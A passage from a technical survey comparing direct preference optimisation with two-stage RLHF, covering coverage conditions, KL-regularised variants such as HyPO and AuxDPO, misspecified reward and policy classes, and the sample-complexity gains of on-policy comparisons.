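| Restriction on the policy | Largest possible density ratio |
|---|---|
| None | $10^{30}$ |
| KL divergence of at most 10 | about $1.5\times10^{29}$ |
| Optimal for some reward between $-1$ and 1 | about 22,000 |

A policy can move about 15% of its probability to this response and stay inside the KL ball. KL-ball coverage is therefore almost as demanding as global coverage when some responses are this rare. Bounded scores help much more because they limit every density ratio to $e^{2R'/\beta}$, the same kind of limit as in the guarantee for greedy learning. The KL-ball theorem does not use this stronger bound.

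The difference between the two routes is one of convenience. A developer can clip a reward model's output with a line of code, and the limit then applies to every response the policy might sample. To limit DPO's implicit reward in the same way, the developer would have to control the policy's probability for every possible response, including those that never appear in training.

Even bounded scores protect the learner only when $\beta$ is fairly large. Suppose all true rewards are 0, but the reward model gives a score of 1 to the response with reference probability one in 10,000. Two-stage RLHF then gives that response 1.5% of the probability at $\beta=0.2$ and nearly 100% at $\beta=0.05$. Song and colleagues conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for two-stage RLHF. The earlier example supports this conjecture, because greedy learning needed on the order of $e^{1/\beta}$ comparisons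 despite perfect coverage of the optimal policy.

### Using unlabelled samples to control the KL divergence

Nobody can list the policies in $\Pi$ and delete those with a high KL divergence. Song and colleagues instead add a penalty to the DPO loss and call the result hybrid preference optimisation, or HyPO. It minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

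where $\lambda$ is a weight that the developer tunes. DPO's derivation already includes a KL penalty, but its loss applies that penalty only through the recorded pairs. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) had already made this criticism of DPO and IPO, and proposed adding a separate regularisation term.

Each step of HyPO uses two batches. One contains recorded comparisons and supplies the gradient of the DPO loss. For the other, the current policy writes new responses to prompts from the dataset, and the algorithm computes how much more likely each is under $\pi_\theta$ than under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. These log-ratios are enough to estimate the gradient of the penalty:

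$$\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

Following this gradient downhill makes a response less likely if the policy gives it a much higher probability than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does. This doesn't require a judge or reward model to assess the new responses.

In the example, $y_3$ makes up 9.5% of the policy's samples, so the algorithm soon encounters it. Its log-ratio is about 67, while that of $y_2$ is about 0.6. The DPO loss doesn't depend on the probability of $y_3$, so only the penalty determines that probability. For any positive $\lambda$, $y_3$ has at most about twice its reference probability at the exact optimum. The penalty therefore restricts the policy more than the KL limit that inspired it, since a limit of 10 would have allowed the bad policy. The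 samples may miss a response that the policy almost never produces, but such a response also contributes almost nothing to the divergence.

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) and other papers add a supervised loss to DPO. That loss uses responses sampled from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so it penalises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ rather than HyPO's $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Moving 9.5% of the probability to $y_3$ raises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ by only 0.1, because this divergence measures how much probability the common responses have lost and is hardly affected by how rare $y_3$ was. The same move raises HyPO's penalty term by about 6.2 before multiplying by $\lambda$.

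HyPO is less efficient than DPO because it has to generate text during training, but it still needs no reward model or value network. In Song and colleagues' experiments, it did better than DPO but not as well as published PPO results. They take this shortfall as a sign that coverage may not explain the whole advantage of two-stage RLHF.

### New responses and new prompts without new labels

In *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, Li, Xu and Yu (2023) studied what a learner can gain from data outside the comparisons. They distinguished three ways of using a fitted reward. A DPO-like learner trains on the recorded responses to the recorded prompts. The usual two-stage learner samples new responses to those prompts. A third learner also uses new prompts, which are easy to collect because nobody has to compare answers. A public collection of a million prompts from real users was already available.

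Their error bound adds up three quantities. Let $\varepsilon_r$ be the largest error in any estimated reward, $\varepsilon_x$ the error from using a finite set of prompts, and $\varepsilon_y$ the error from using a finite set of responses to each prompt. For $\beta=0$, the suboptimality is at most

$$2\varepsilon_r+2\varepsilon_x+2\varepsilon_y\ \text{ for the first learner,}\qquad 2\varepsilon_r+2\varepsilon_x\ \text{ for the second.}$$

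Sampling enough new responses removes $\varepsilon_y$, and adding new prompts reduces $\varepsilon_x$. Neither affects $\varepsilon_r$, which depends on the comparisons.

The bounds are too loose to show that DPO is worse. They allow for every possible policy, including one that puts all its probability on a response missing from the data, so with two recorded responses per prompt $\varepsilon_y$ can be close to its maximum of 1. They also use the worst-case reward error, although comparisons control only an average. Li and colleagues call the analysis quite basic.

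New prompts can help if the reward model generalises better than the policy. Suppose all the comparisons concern cooking questions and judges prefer short answers. The reward model may correctly give high scores to short answers on legal questions too, while a policy trained only on cooking questions still writes long legal answers. Training the policy on legal prompts, with the reward model scoring its answers, would then teach it to write shorter ones.

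Li and colleagues tested the idea on simulated problems with a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.01$. The short 2024 version of *Policy Optimization in RLHF* reports that the learner with new prompts did best, even when the policy had the same good features as the reward model. The equivalence theorem predicts no gain when the policy and reward classes match exactly and training reaches the optimum, so presumably one of those conditions failed.

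With language models, the gain from adding prompts may be small. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts in a summarisation task and saw almost no improvement. But all their prompts asked for the same kind of summary, so the policy may have had little left to learn from new ones.

None of these methods collects new labels. New samples can show that the policy has drifted far from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, or which responses the reward model would now encourage, but not that the reward model is wrong. If $\hat r$ gives a deceptive response a high score, sampling that response again returns the same score. A single new comparison by the judge would be evidence against the score, and a few dozen might correct it.

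### When the reward is simpler than the policy

Fresh samples nevertheless seem to help in practice, and Swamy and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to find out why. They trained a policy with DPO and fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, starting both from the same model. They then sampled 25 responses to each prompt from the policy, used the reward model to select the best and worst, and trained the policy on these pairs with another round of DPO. The policy improved again without new human judgements. Because both rounds used the same optimiser and the same kind of regularisation, Swamy and colleagues doubt that coverage and poor regularisation explain the whole benefit of fresh samples.

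Their explanation is that judging a response is often easier than writing one. In a maze, for example, a few routes that reach the goal may be enough to learn what counts as success, but a policy has to specify which way to turn at every junction. A reward model trained on limited data may therefore learn a simple and roughly correct reward. The second stage searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all policies in $\Pi$.

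The two classes are equally large when they match, so the number of candidates does not support this explanation. The explanation requires training to find simple rewards with less data than complicated ones in the same class. Swamy and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks behave this way, but they do not prove it for reward models.

They did test two predictions. When summaries are only two words long, writing one should be about as easy as judging one, and the extra round raised the win rate by about one percentage point at most. When the reward is word overlap with a particular human summary, judging requires knowing that summary, and anyone who knows it could write it out. The extra round gave no improvement in this case.

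They also prove that DPO would match two-stage RLHF if it could search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, provided that the second stage of RLHF can represent its optimum exactly. As with bounded scores, RLHF's advantage comes from searching a smaller set of policies, and using a reward model is the only practical way they know to restrict the search.

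## When the reward class or the policy class is too small

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the model being trained can represent its target, which is the true reward $r^*$ for the reward model in two-stage RLHF and the regularised optimum $\pi^*$ for the policy in DPO. A class of rewards or policies that leaves out its target is misspecified, and the two methods can then give different results even with unlimited comparisons and good coverage.

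The equivalence Swamy and colleagues proved requires the reward and policy classes to match, but developers often use classes that don't. For example, InstructGPT paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy, as *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* points out.

### Two failures that mirror each other

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a formal one, a casual one and an awkward mixture of the two. Their rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives each a third of the probability. Suppose also that training can adjust only one number $w$ in the policy:

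$$\pi_w \propto (e^{w},\, e^{-w},\, 1).$$

Changing $w$ shifts probability between the formal and casual responses, but the log-probability of the mixture stays halfway between theirs. Up to a constant, the implicit reward is $(\beta w, -\beta w, 0)$.

The judge prefers the formal response and the casual response over the mixture, each 73% of the time. A positive $w$ would fit the formal response's win rate, and a negative $w$ would fit the casual response's. The best compromise is $w=0$, so DPO returns $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for any $\beta$.

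A reward model that can score the three responses separately learns their rewards exactly. The second stage of RLHF then looks for the best policy of the form $\pi_w$. With $\beta=0.2$, it gives 99% of the probability to one of the two good responses and scores 0.78 on the regularised objective $J_\beta$, compared with 0.67 for DPO. (If $\beta$ is one third or more, the penalty makes $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the best policy in the class, and the two routes agree.)

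*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* gives this example and also its reverse, in which the policy can take any form but the reward model must score the mixture halfway between the other two responses. The best-fitting reward is then the same for all three responses, so RLHF gains nothing by moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. DPO finds $\pi^*$, which gives the mixture only 0.3% probability and scores 0.92. RLHF can therefore go wrong when the reward model is misspecified, just as DPO can when the policy class is misspecified.

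With unlimited data and exact optimisation, the paper's general results are as follows.

| | Reward class contains $r^*$ | Reward class leaves out $r^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains $\pi^*$ | Both routes find $\pi^*$ | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy class leaves out $\pi^*$ | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

In the last case, the two routes still give equally good policies if the classes match. If the policies' implicit rewards include every reward the reward model can represent and others besides, DPO fits the comparisons at least as closely. But a closer average fit to the recorded pairs doesn't guarantee a better policy, and the paper constructs some cases where DPO gives the better policy and others where the other route does.

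The paper also tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, by freezing parts of the network. RLHF did better than DPO when the reward was exact and the first half of the policy was frozen. DPO did better when the whole policy was trainable and the reward model could adjust only its last block and output layer. But the DPO runs used new judgements from the true reward during training, which may partly explain why DPO beat RLHF with the weak reward model.

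### DPO as a weighted compromise

In the first example, DPO failed to improve on $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO can also make the policy worse, depending on which pairs the judge compared.

Let $n_{yy'}$ be the number of times the judge compares $y$ with $y'$. For a single prompt, the expected DPO loss is a constant plus

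$$\sum_{y,y'} n_{yy'}\;\mathrm{kl}\big(P^*(y\succ y')\,\|\,P_\pi(y\succ y')\big),$$

where $P^*$ is the judge's true win rate, $P_\pi$ is the win rate that the policy's implicit reward predicts, and $\mathrm{kl}$ is the KL divergence between two coin flips with those probabilities. The constant is the judge's own randomness, which no policy can change.

If the policy class contains $\pi^*$, every term can be zero at once, and the counts don't matter as long as the comparisons connect all the responses. If the class doesn't contain $\pi^*$, DPO trades off errors on some pairs against errors on others, and the counts determine which pairs matter most.

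Gopalan and colleagues use the same policy class as before, but now the casual response is best, with a reward of 2, against 1 for the formal response and 0 for the mixture. If the judge compared only formal with casual, DPO would set $\beta w=-0.5$, which favours the casual response. If the judge compared only formal with the mixture, DPO would set $\beta w=1$, which favours the formal response. Fitting those comparisons requires raising the formal response above the mixture, which in this class also lowers the casual response.

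The results for $\beta=1$ and unlimited data are:

| Policy | Probability of the best response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally common | 48% | 1.17 |
| DPO, 90% formal against mixture, 5% each for the others | 16% | 0.87 |
| Best policy in the class on $J_\beta$ | 67% | 1.42 |

If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction once comparisons of formal with the mixture exceed about 65% of the data. Two-stage RLHF would reach the last row with any of these counts if its reward model can score the three responses separately. If the reward model could only represent rewards of the form $(a,-a,0)$, two-stage RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO.

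Global coverage holds here because the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third, so no density ratio can exceed 3. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO to find the best policy. This is consistent with the earlier guarantee under global coverage, which multiplies the coverage coefficient by the error of the implicit reward, because no policy in this class can make that error small.

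The reversal does need an unusual dataset, though. Two independent draws from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would produce the three pairs equally often, and DPO would then set $\beta w\approx-0.43$, in the right direction. We can see why by considering small reward gaps, where the logistic function is nearly a straight line. Fitting the policy to independent pairs is then close to a least-squares regression, with the solution

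$$\beta w=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r^*,s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}.$$

Here $s=(1,-1,0)$ describes how each log-probability changes with $w$, and the covariance and variance are over responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For large $\beta$, RLHF with the true reward has the same solution, which is $-0.5$ in this example. A policy class that is too small is therefore most dangerous when the pairs come from a source other than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as in the datasets that pair a strong model's responses with a weak model's.

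### A correction with extra variables

Gopalan and colleagues propose a method called AuxDPO to reduce the dependence on pair counts. It adds a free number $\delta(x,y)$ to the implicit reward of each response in the DPO loss. Without a restriction, these numbers could fit the comparisons by themselves and leave the policy unchanged. AuxDPO therefore requires

$$\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=0,$$

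where the gradient is with respect to the policy's weights. Near $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, adding such a $\delta$ to the true reward would not change which small adjustment of the weights is best.

In the example, this condition means that $\delta$ must be the same for the formal and casual responses. The true reward then splits into two parts:

$$(1,2,0)=(-0.5,\,0.5,\,0)+(1.5,\,1.5,\,0).$$

The policy can represent the first part, and $\delta$ accounts for the second. AuxDPO therefore finds $\beta w=-0.5$ regardless of how often each pair is compared, as long as the comparisons connect all three responses.

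The theory behind this correction requires a large $\beta$, so that the best policy stays close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With $\beta=10$, the best policy has $\beta w\approx-0.53$, and the correction is almost exact. With $\beta=1$, the best policy has $\beta w\approx-1$, so AuxDPO moves only half as far as it should.

The method adds $2n$ trainable numbers for $n$ comparisons, which is few compared with the billions of weights in a language model. It also needs the gradient of the reference policy's log-probability for every recorded response. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the exact condition with a penalty computed on each batch.

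That replacement matters because, with 150,000 pairs and 8 billion trainable weights, the condition amounts to 8 billion equations in 300,000 unknowns. If the gradients are linearly independent, the only solution is $\delta=0$, and the method reduces to DPO. Any benefit in full fine-tuning would then depend on letting $\delta$ violate the condition slightly, which the theory doesn't cover.

In the paper's tests, AuxDPO usually did better than DPO. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 25% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. After training on a general preference dataset, it answered 39% correctly with AuxDPO and 27% with DPO. The tests didn't include two-stage RLHF, so they don't show how close AuxDPO comes to matching it.

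### Counting the weights on each side

With a limited number of comparisons, the size of each class matters as well as its contents. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compared the two routes for rewards that are linear in $d_R$ features $\phi(x,y)$ and policies of the form

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)\propto e^{w\cdot\psi(x,y)},$$

where $\psi$ has $d_P$ features. They measure success by raw reward. Let $\pi^\star$ be the policy with the highest raw reward and $D=\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Leaving out constants, logarithms and coverage factors, they bound the suboptimality by

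$$\beta D+\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\ \text{ for RLHF,}\qquad \beta D+\frac{d_P}{\beta n}\ \text{ for DPO.}$$

The term $\beta D$ is the raw reward lost by optimising $J_\beta$ instead of the reward itself. The other term comes from estimation error. For DPO, the comparisons determine $\beta$ times the policy's weights, so the error in the weights is about $\sqrt{d_P/n}/\beta$. The loss on $J_\beta$ is about $\beta$ times the square of that error, which gives $d_P/(\beta n)$.

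RLHF can make its bound small by setting $\beta$ close to zero. This is safe here only because the coverage factor measures the feature direction that the data cover worst, so a finite factor means that the data cover every policy. DPO faces a trade-off, since reducing $\beta$ increases its estimation term. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{d_P}{Dn}},\qquad \beta D+\frac{d_P}{\beta n}=2\sqrt{\frac{d_P D}{n}}.$$

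As with the earlier fast rates, the $1/n$ term helps only while $\beta$ stays fixed. With the best $\beta$ for raw reward, DPO's bound falls as $1/\sqrt n$, like RLHF's.

Suppose $n=10{,}000$ and the best response has reference probability 0.01, so that $D\approx4.6$. With $d_P=100$, the best $\beta$ for DPO is about 0.047, and the formulas give:

| $d_R$ | $d_P$ | RLHF, $\beta$ near zero | DPO, best $\beta$ |
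|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

The first row is the clearest case for RLHF, because DPO would need $4Dd_P/d_R \approx 184$ times as many comparisons to match RLHF's bound.

The difference in the second row may not be real. If both routes use the same features and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ also has the form $\pi_w$, the reward and policy classes match. The two routes then return the same policy for any $\beta$, so the smaller bound applies to both. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* likewise finds no difference in the number of comparisons needed when the same features determine the reward and the change from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

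This also undercuts a claim by Nika and colleagues that DPO does better when $\beta$ is fixed and $n$ is much larger than the common dimension. Their bound for RLHF doesn't use the curvature of $J_\beta$, and using it gives RLHF a $1/n$ rate for fixed $\beta$ too. When $n$ is smaller than the dimension, as is usual for language models, neither bound gives any information, because both estimation terms are above 1 for any $\beta\le1$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bounds therefore don't support their suggestion that RLHF has the advantage in that case.

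The third row conflicts with the theorem's conditions. For the policy class to contain $\pi^*$, every reward feature must be a combination of policy features, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. (The paper states this condition for the columns of the two feature matrices, but it makes sense only for their rows.) A reward with 1,000 features and a policy with 100 can satisfy this condition only if most of the reward features are redundant. Redundant features add no directions in which responses to the same prompt vary, so they shouldn't make the reward harder to learn, and RLHF's figure would be 0.10 or less.

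Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward that is not linear. If the best linear reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ on any response, RLHF's bound grows by $2\epsilon_{\text{app}}$, which more data can't reduce. For DPO, the extra term is at most of order $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{w^*}\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where $\pi_{w^*}$ is the best approximation to $\pi^*$ in the policy class. They argue that this term vanishes if $\beta$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ and the divergence stays bounded.

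That argument assumes that the policy class contains $\pi^*$ or a policy very close to it, so it covers the case where only the reward class is wrong. If the policy class is too small as well, reducing $\beta$ may not help. In the first three-response example, DPO stays at $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for every $\beta$ and every amount of data, and its expected reward is a third below the maximum.

### Why a reward may be simpler than a policy

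The comparison therefore depends largely on whether $d_R$ is smaller than $d_P$. Nika and colleagues expect the difference to be greatest in tasks with several steps, and writing a response token by token is such a task.

Suppose a response has two words, and its reward is 1 if the second word is polite and 0 otherwise. The reference policy begins with A or B equally often. It follows A with a polite word half the time, but B only 1% of the time. With $\beta=0.2$, the optimal policy begins with A 97% of the time, although the first word has no effect on the reward. A reward model therefore only has to recognise polite words, while a policy also has to learn how likely $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is to choose a polite word after each first word.

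In general, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by $e^{q^*/\beta}$ and rescales. For the last token of a response, $q^*$ is the reward. For an earlier token, it depends on everything that might follow:

$$q^*(\text{token})=\beta\log\mathbb E_{\text{next}\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{q^*(\text{next})/\beta}\big].$$

DPO must therefore represent a combination of the reward and the reference policy's action probabilities, even if the reward alone follows a simple rule. Swamy and colleagues make a related point about the equivalence of rewards and policies. Exponentiating and normalizing $q^*$ gives the policy, but computing $q^*$ from the reward requires solving a reinforcement-learning problem.

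*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* proves a version of this for two-token responses. The reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features. The weights for the second token are known, so the learner estimates only those for the first. A reward model limited to at most $k$ features has a mean squared error of order $k\log d/n$ on the recorded reward gaps. In DPO, the effect of the second token spreads over all the features of the first, and no estimator can do better than order $d/n$ once $n$ exceeds roughly $d^2$. With $d=1{,}000$ and $k=10$, these expressions differ by a factor of about 14.

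The advantage comes from limiting the number of features, which ordinary reward training doesn't do. Enforcing the limit exactly could mean searching through all of the more than $10^{23}$ sets of 10 features out of 1,000. The paper also analyses a practical method that penalises the total size of the weights, but its guarantee is only of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. At $n=d^2$, where the lower bound for DPO begins to apply, this is about 0.008, compared with 0.001 for DPO, so the theorem doesn't prove that the practical method is better than DPO.

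Real rewards may also be less sparse than in this example. The paper cites Yao and colleagues, who found that an effective reward model can use between 4.2% and 7.5% of a frozen network's features. With 4,096 features, $d$ would then be only about 1.6 to 2.9 times $k\log d$.

There is some direct evidence that rewards are easier to learn. Swamy and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model on the same summarisation data, starting from the same network: an ordinary reward model with a single output, one that used the sum of a policy's token log-probabilities, and DPO's implicit reward. The first was the most accurate on held-out comparisons and the third the least, and the models ranked in the same order when picking the best of many new summaries. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as reward models of the policy's size, as we would expect if good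 summaries are easier to recognise than to write.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* reports a similar result for GPT-2 Large with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. The ordinary reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

Neither result shows whether DPO struggles because it has too little data or because its policy class is too small. Enough comparisons should eventually close the gap if the class contains $\pi^*$ and the data cover the relevant responses, but if the class leaves out $\pi^*$, some of the gap can remain however many comparisons are added. Swamy and colleagues trained on increasing fractions of their dataset and found that a policy using the reward model's rankings of fresh samples stayed 10 to 12 percentage points ahead of DPO. They suggest that even the full dataset was far too small to specify a good policy directly.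 A policy class that is too small would also explain a constant gap, and training larger policies on much more data could help distinguish the two explanations.

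## The case for new comparisons during training

A frozen dataset may contain enough information to identify a good policy, but collecting that information may take many comparisons. If judges also compare responses from the policy being trained, the learner can test its reward estimate on the responses it is about to favour. The theoretical questions are how many comparisons this saves and whether it removes the need for a reference policy with good coverage.

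### What new labels add to partial coverage

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, studied the KL-regularised objective with rewards that are linear in features. Let $\theta$ be the true weights, $\hat\theta$ the fitted ones and $\hat\pi$ the KL-regularised optimum for the fitted reward. Write $\phi_{\text{ref}}$ for the average features of the reference policy's responses. For any comparison policy $\pi$ of the same form, their analysis gives

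$$J_\beta(\pi)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)=(\theta-\hat\theta)\cdot(\phi_\pi-\phi_{\text{ref}})+(\hat\theta-\theta)\cdot(\phi_{\hat\pi}-\phi_{\text{ref}})-\beta\,\mathbb E_x[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)].$$

The first term is the amount by which the learner underestimates $\pi$. It is small if the frozen data cover $\pi$, and partial coverage here means only that they do. The second term is the amount by which the learner overestimates its own policy. Xiong and colleagues use pessimism to control this term when the data are frozen, and their guarantee for $J_\beta$ has the same form as the one Zhu and colleagues proved for raw reward.

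New labels are another way to control the second term. Suppose judges compare $m$ responses from the current policy with $m$ responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in each round. These comparisons measure the advantage that the learner may have overestimated. If the estimate was too high, the next fit corrects it and the learner moves to a different policy.

With $d$ features, the learner can move in unfamiliar directions in only a limited number of rounds. Let $z_t=\phi_{\hat\pi_t}-\phi_{\text{ref}}$ be the feature difference in round $t$, scaled to length at most 1, and let $Z_t$ be the identity matrix plus the sum of $z_sz_s^\top$ over earlier rounds. A lemma that Xiong and colleagues use limits the number of rounds in which $z_t^\top Z_t^{-1}z_t$ can exceed 1 to at most about 390 for $d=100$. In any other round, with $m$ comparisons per round, the overestimate is of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, ignoring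 logarithms and the size of the rewards. Reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $d$ rounds of $d/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons each.

Under this argument, the learner can be greedy as long as the frozen data cover the target. Xiong and colleagues also give a version for learners that start without such data. According to Kim and colleagues, that version needs batches and rounds of the same order and must compute a new exploratory policy after every round.

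The hybrid arrangement resembles some industrial practice. Xiong and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 2 started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the training mixture as they collected more. But the analysis doesn't show that frozen data are worse, since pessimistic methods also need the data to cover only one policy. Showing that would require a lower bound on the error of any learner that uses only frozen data.

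### Coverage as a ratio of variances

Kim and colleagues (January 2026) prove such a bound. They consider policies of the form

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{w\cdot\phi(x,y)},$$

where feature vectors have length at most 1 and the weight vector $w$ has size at most $R$. The target $\pi^*$ has weights $w^*$, so the true reward is $\beta w^*\cdot\phi(x,y)$ plus a function of the prompt. For rewards of a given size, halving $\beta$ doubles the $R$ that the learner has to allow.

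They measure coverage with the feature covariance $V(\pi)$, averaged over prompts. The coverage of $\pi'$ by $\pi$ is the smallest $C$ for which

$$u^\top V(\pi')\,u\;\le\;C\,u^\top V(\pi)\,u\qquad\text{for every vector }u.$$

The coverage is the largest ratio of a feature combination's variance under $\pi'$ to its variance under $\pi$, taken over all weighted sums of features. In the example with reference probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the target for $\beta=0.2$ gives the third response 60% of the probability. The indicator for the third response has variance $0.6\times0.4=0.24$ under the target and $0.01\times0.99=0.0099$ under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The coverage is therefore about 24, while the largest density ratio is 60.

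In the worst case, this quantity grows exponentially with $R$. One example has one-hot features, a target that gives $d$ responses roughly equal probability, and a limit of $R$ on the sum of the absolute weights. Because weights are exponents, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can give one of these responses a probability about $e^R$ times smaller than the target does. The variance of a rare response's indicator is close to the response's probability, so the coverage is also about $e^R$. If rewards differ by 1, $R$ is about $1/\beta$, so coverage can be as bad as the earlier limit on density ratios, $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 22,000 for $\beta=0.1$. If $R$ limits the Euclidean length of $w$ instead, the growth is $e^{\sqrt2R}/d$. With other features, coverage may grow only polynomially.

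### The best that pairs from the reference policy can do

The lower bound applies to every method that learns weights $w$ from $n$ independent pairs written by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, including DPO and pessimistic methods. For some reference policy and some target, with $C$ of order $e^R$, the expected error is at least

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big]\;\ge\;c\,\min\left\{\frac Cn,\;\frac1{d^2}\right\}$$

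for a constant $c$. The sum of the absolute errors in the weights is at least of order $d\sqrt{C/n}$, until it reaches a constant.

In the hard case, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ nearly always writes one common response and gives each of $d$ others probability $e^{1-R}$. The target is almost uniform, but it gives half of the rare responses slightly higher probability than the other half, and the learner has to find out which half. Every rare response needs its own comparisons, so the total error grows with $d$.

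Suppose $d=100$, $R=10$ and $\beta=0.1$. Each rare response has a probability of 0.012% and is paired with the common one in about 240 of a million pairs, so the standard error of its estimated reward is about 0.14. Dividing by $\beta$ gives an error of 1.4 in its weight, enough to make its probability relative to the common one about four times too high or too low. If the pairs came from a policy close to the target, each response would appear in about 2% of them, and a million comparisons would reduce the error in the weight to about 0.14. Reaching the same error with pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would take nearly 100 million comparisons.

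The printed proof takes $\beta=1$. For smaller $\beta$, a given difference in weights produces a smaller difference in reward, and the same proof gives $C/(\beta^2n)$ in place of $C/n$. The loss on $J_\beta$ is $\beta$ times the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which is nearly equal for policies this close together, so the loss is of order $C/(\beta n)$. This has the same form as the fast rates for the KL-regularised objective, so with frozen pairs even the fast rate has to include a factor for coverage.

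When $R$ limits the Euclidean length, the lower bound for the error is $\sqrt{dC/n}$. This bound does not grow with dimension, because $C$ here contains a factor of $1/d$ that cancels the $d$. In this case, the reference policy with the worst coverage has only one very rare response, so the learner has only one quantity that is hard to estimate.

### How one round improves the next

Kim and colleagues compare this with on-policy DPO. In the first round, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ generates $n$ pairs of responses, judges label them, and DPO fits a policy. That policy generates the next $n$ pairs, judges label them, and DPO fits again. Each fit uses only the latest batch, and the loss always uses the original $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The method has no exploration bonus.

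Suppose that in the three-response example the first round estimates the third reward as 0.6 instead of 1. The new policy gives the third response 17% of the probability, so 28% of the next pairs compare it with one of the others. The coverage of the target improves from 24 to 1.7. Another 1,000 comparisons, drawn from the new policy, measure the third reward with a standard error of about 0.13. Reaching the same precision with pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would take about 14,000 comparisons.

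The first batch can also produce a misleading reward estimate. If the third response loses most of its early comparisons by chance and its estimated reward is $-0.5$, the new policy gives it less than 0.1% of the probability. The next 1,000 pairs will then contain only one or two useful ones, and the learner may be slow to correct the estimate. The first batch must therefore be large enough to make this error unlikely.

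The theorem makes this precise by following the distance between the learned weights and $w^*$. Let $C_*(r)$ be the worst coverage of the target by any policy whose weights are within $r$ of $w^*$. It is never more than $e^{2r}$. If the current policy is within $r_k$, the next one is very probably within $r_{k+1}$, where

$$r_{k+1}^2=\xi\,C_*(r_k),\qquad \xi=\frac{52\,e^{4\beta R}\,d}{\lambda\,\beta^2\,n}\,\log\frac{9\beta Rn}{\delta}.$$

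This is the version for Euclidean distance. Here $\lambda$ is the smallest variance of the features in any direction under $\pi^*$. The result requires $r_{k+1}$ to be at most $R$ and at most $1/(2\beta)$.

For example, let $C_*(r)=e^{2r}$, $R=5$ and $\beta=0.2$, and suppose the batch is large enough that $\sqrt\xi=0.01$. The bound on the distance falls from 5 to 1.48, then to 0.044, and then to about 0.010, where it stays. Each improvement in the policy improves the coverage of the next batch, until coverage is nearly perfect and only label noise remains. With batches one-twelfth as large, the first bound would be 5.14, which is worse than the starting value, so the theorem would not guarantee any improvement.

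The full theorem requires a batch size of at least order

$$C_*(R)\,\frac{e^{4\beta R}\,d}{\lambda}$$

up to logarithms. On-policy learning therefore doesn't avoid the cost of poor initial coverage. It has to pay that cost in the first round, but the cost no longer multiplies the number of comparisons needed for high accuracy.

All this assumes that the new labels come from a judge with the true reward, not from a reward model trained on the frozen comparisons.

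### Where the logarithm applies

Kim and colleagues summarise the total number of comparisons on-policy DPO needs as $C_*(R)\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error in the weights, compared with $C_*(R)/\varepsilon^2$ for frozen data. Logarithmic growth would be surprising, because the earlier error bound for linear rewards implies that label noise ordinarily makes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons necessary, however good the coverage.

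The detailed result does include this cost. With $\beta$ of order $1/R$, and leaving out the factors in $d$ and $\lambda$, the number of comparisons per round and the number of rounds are

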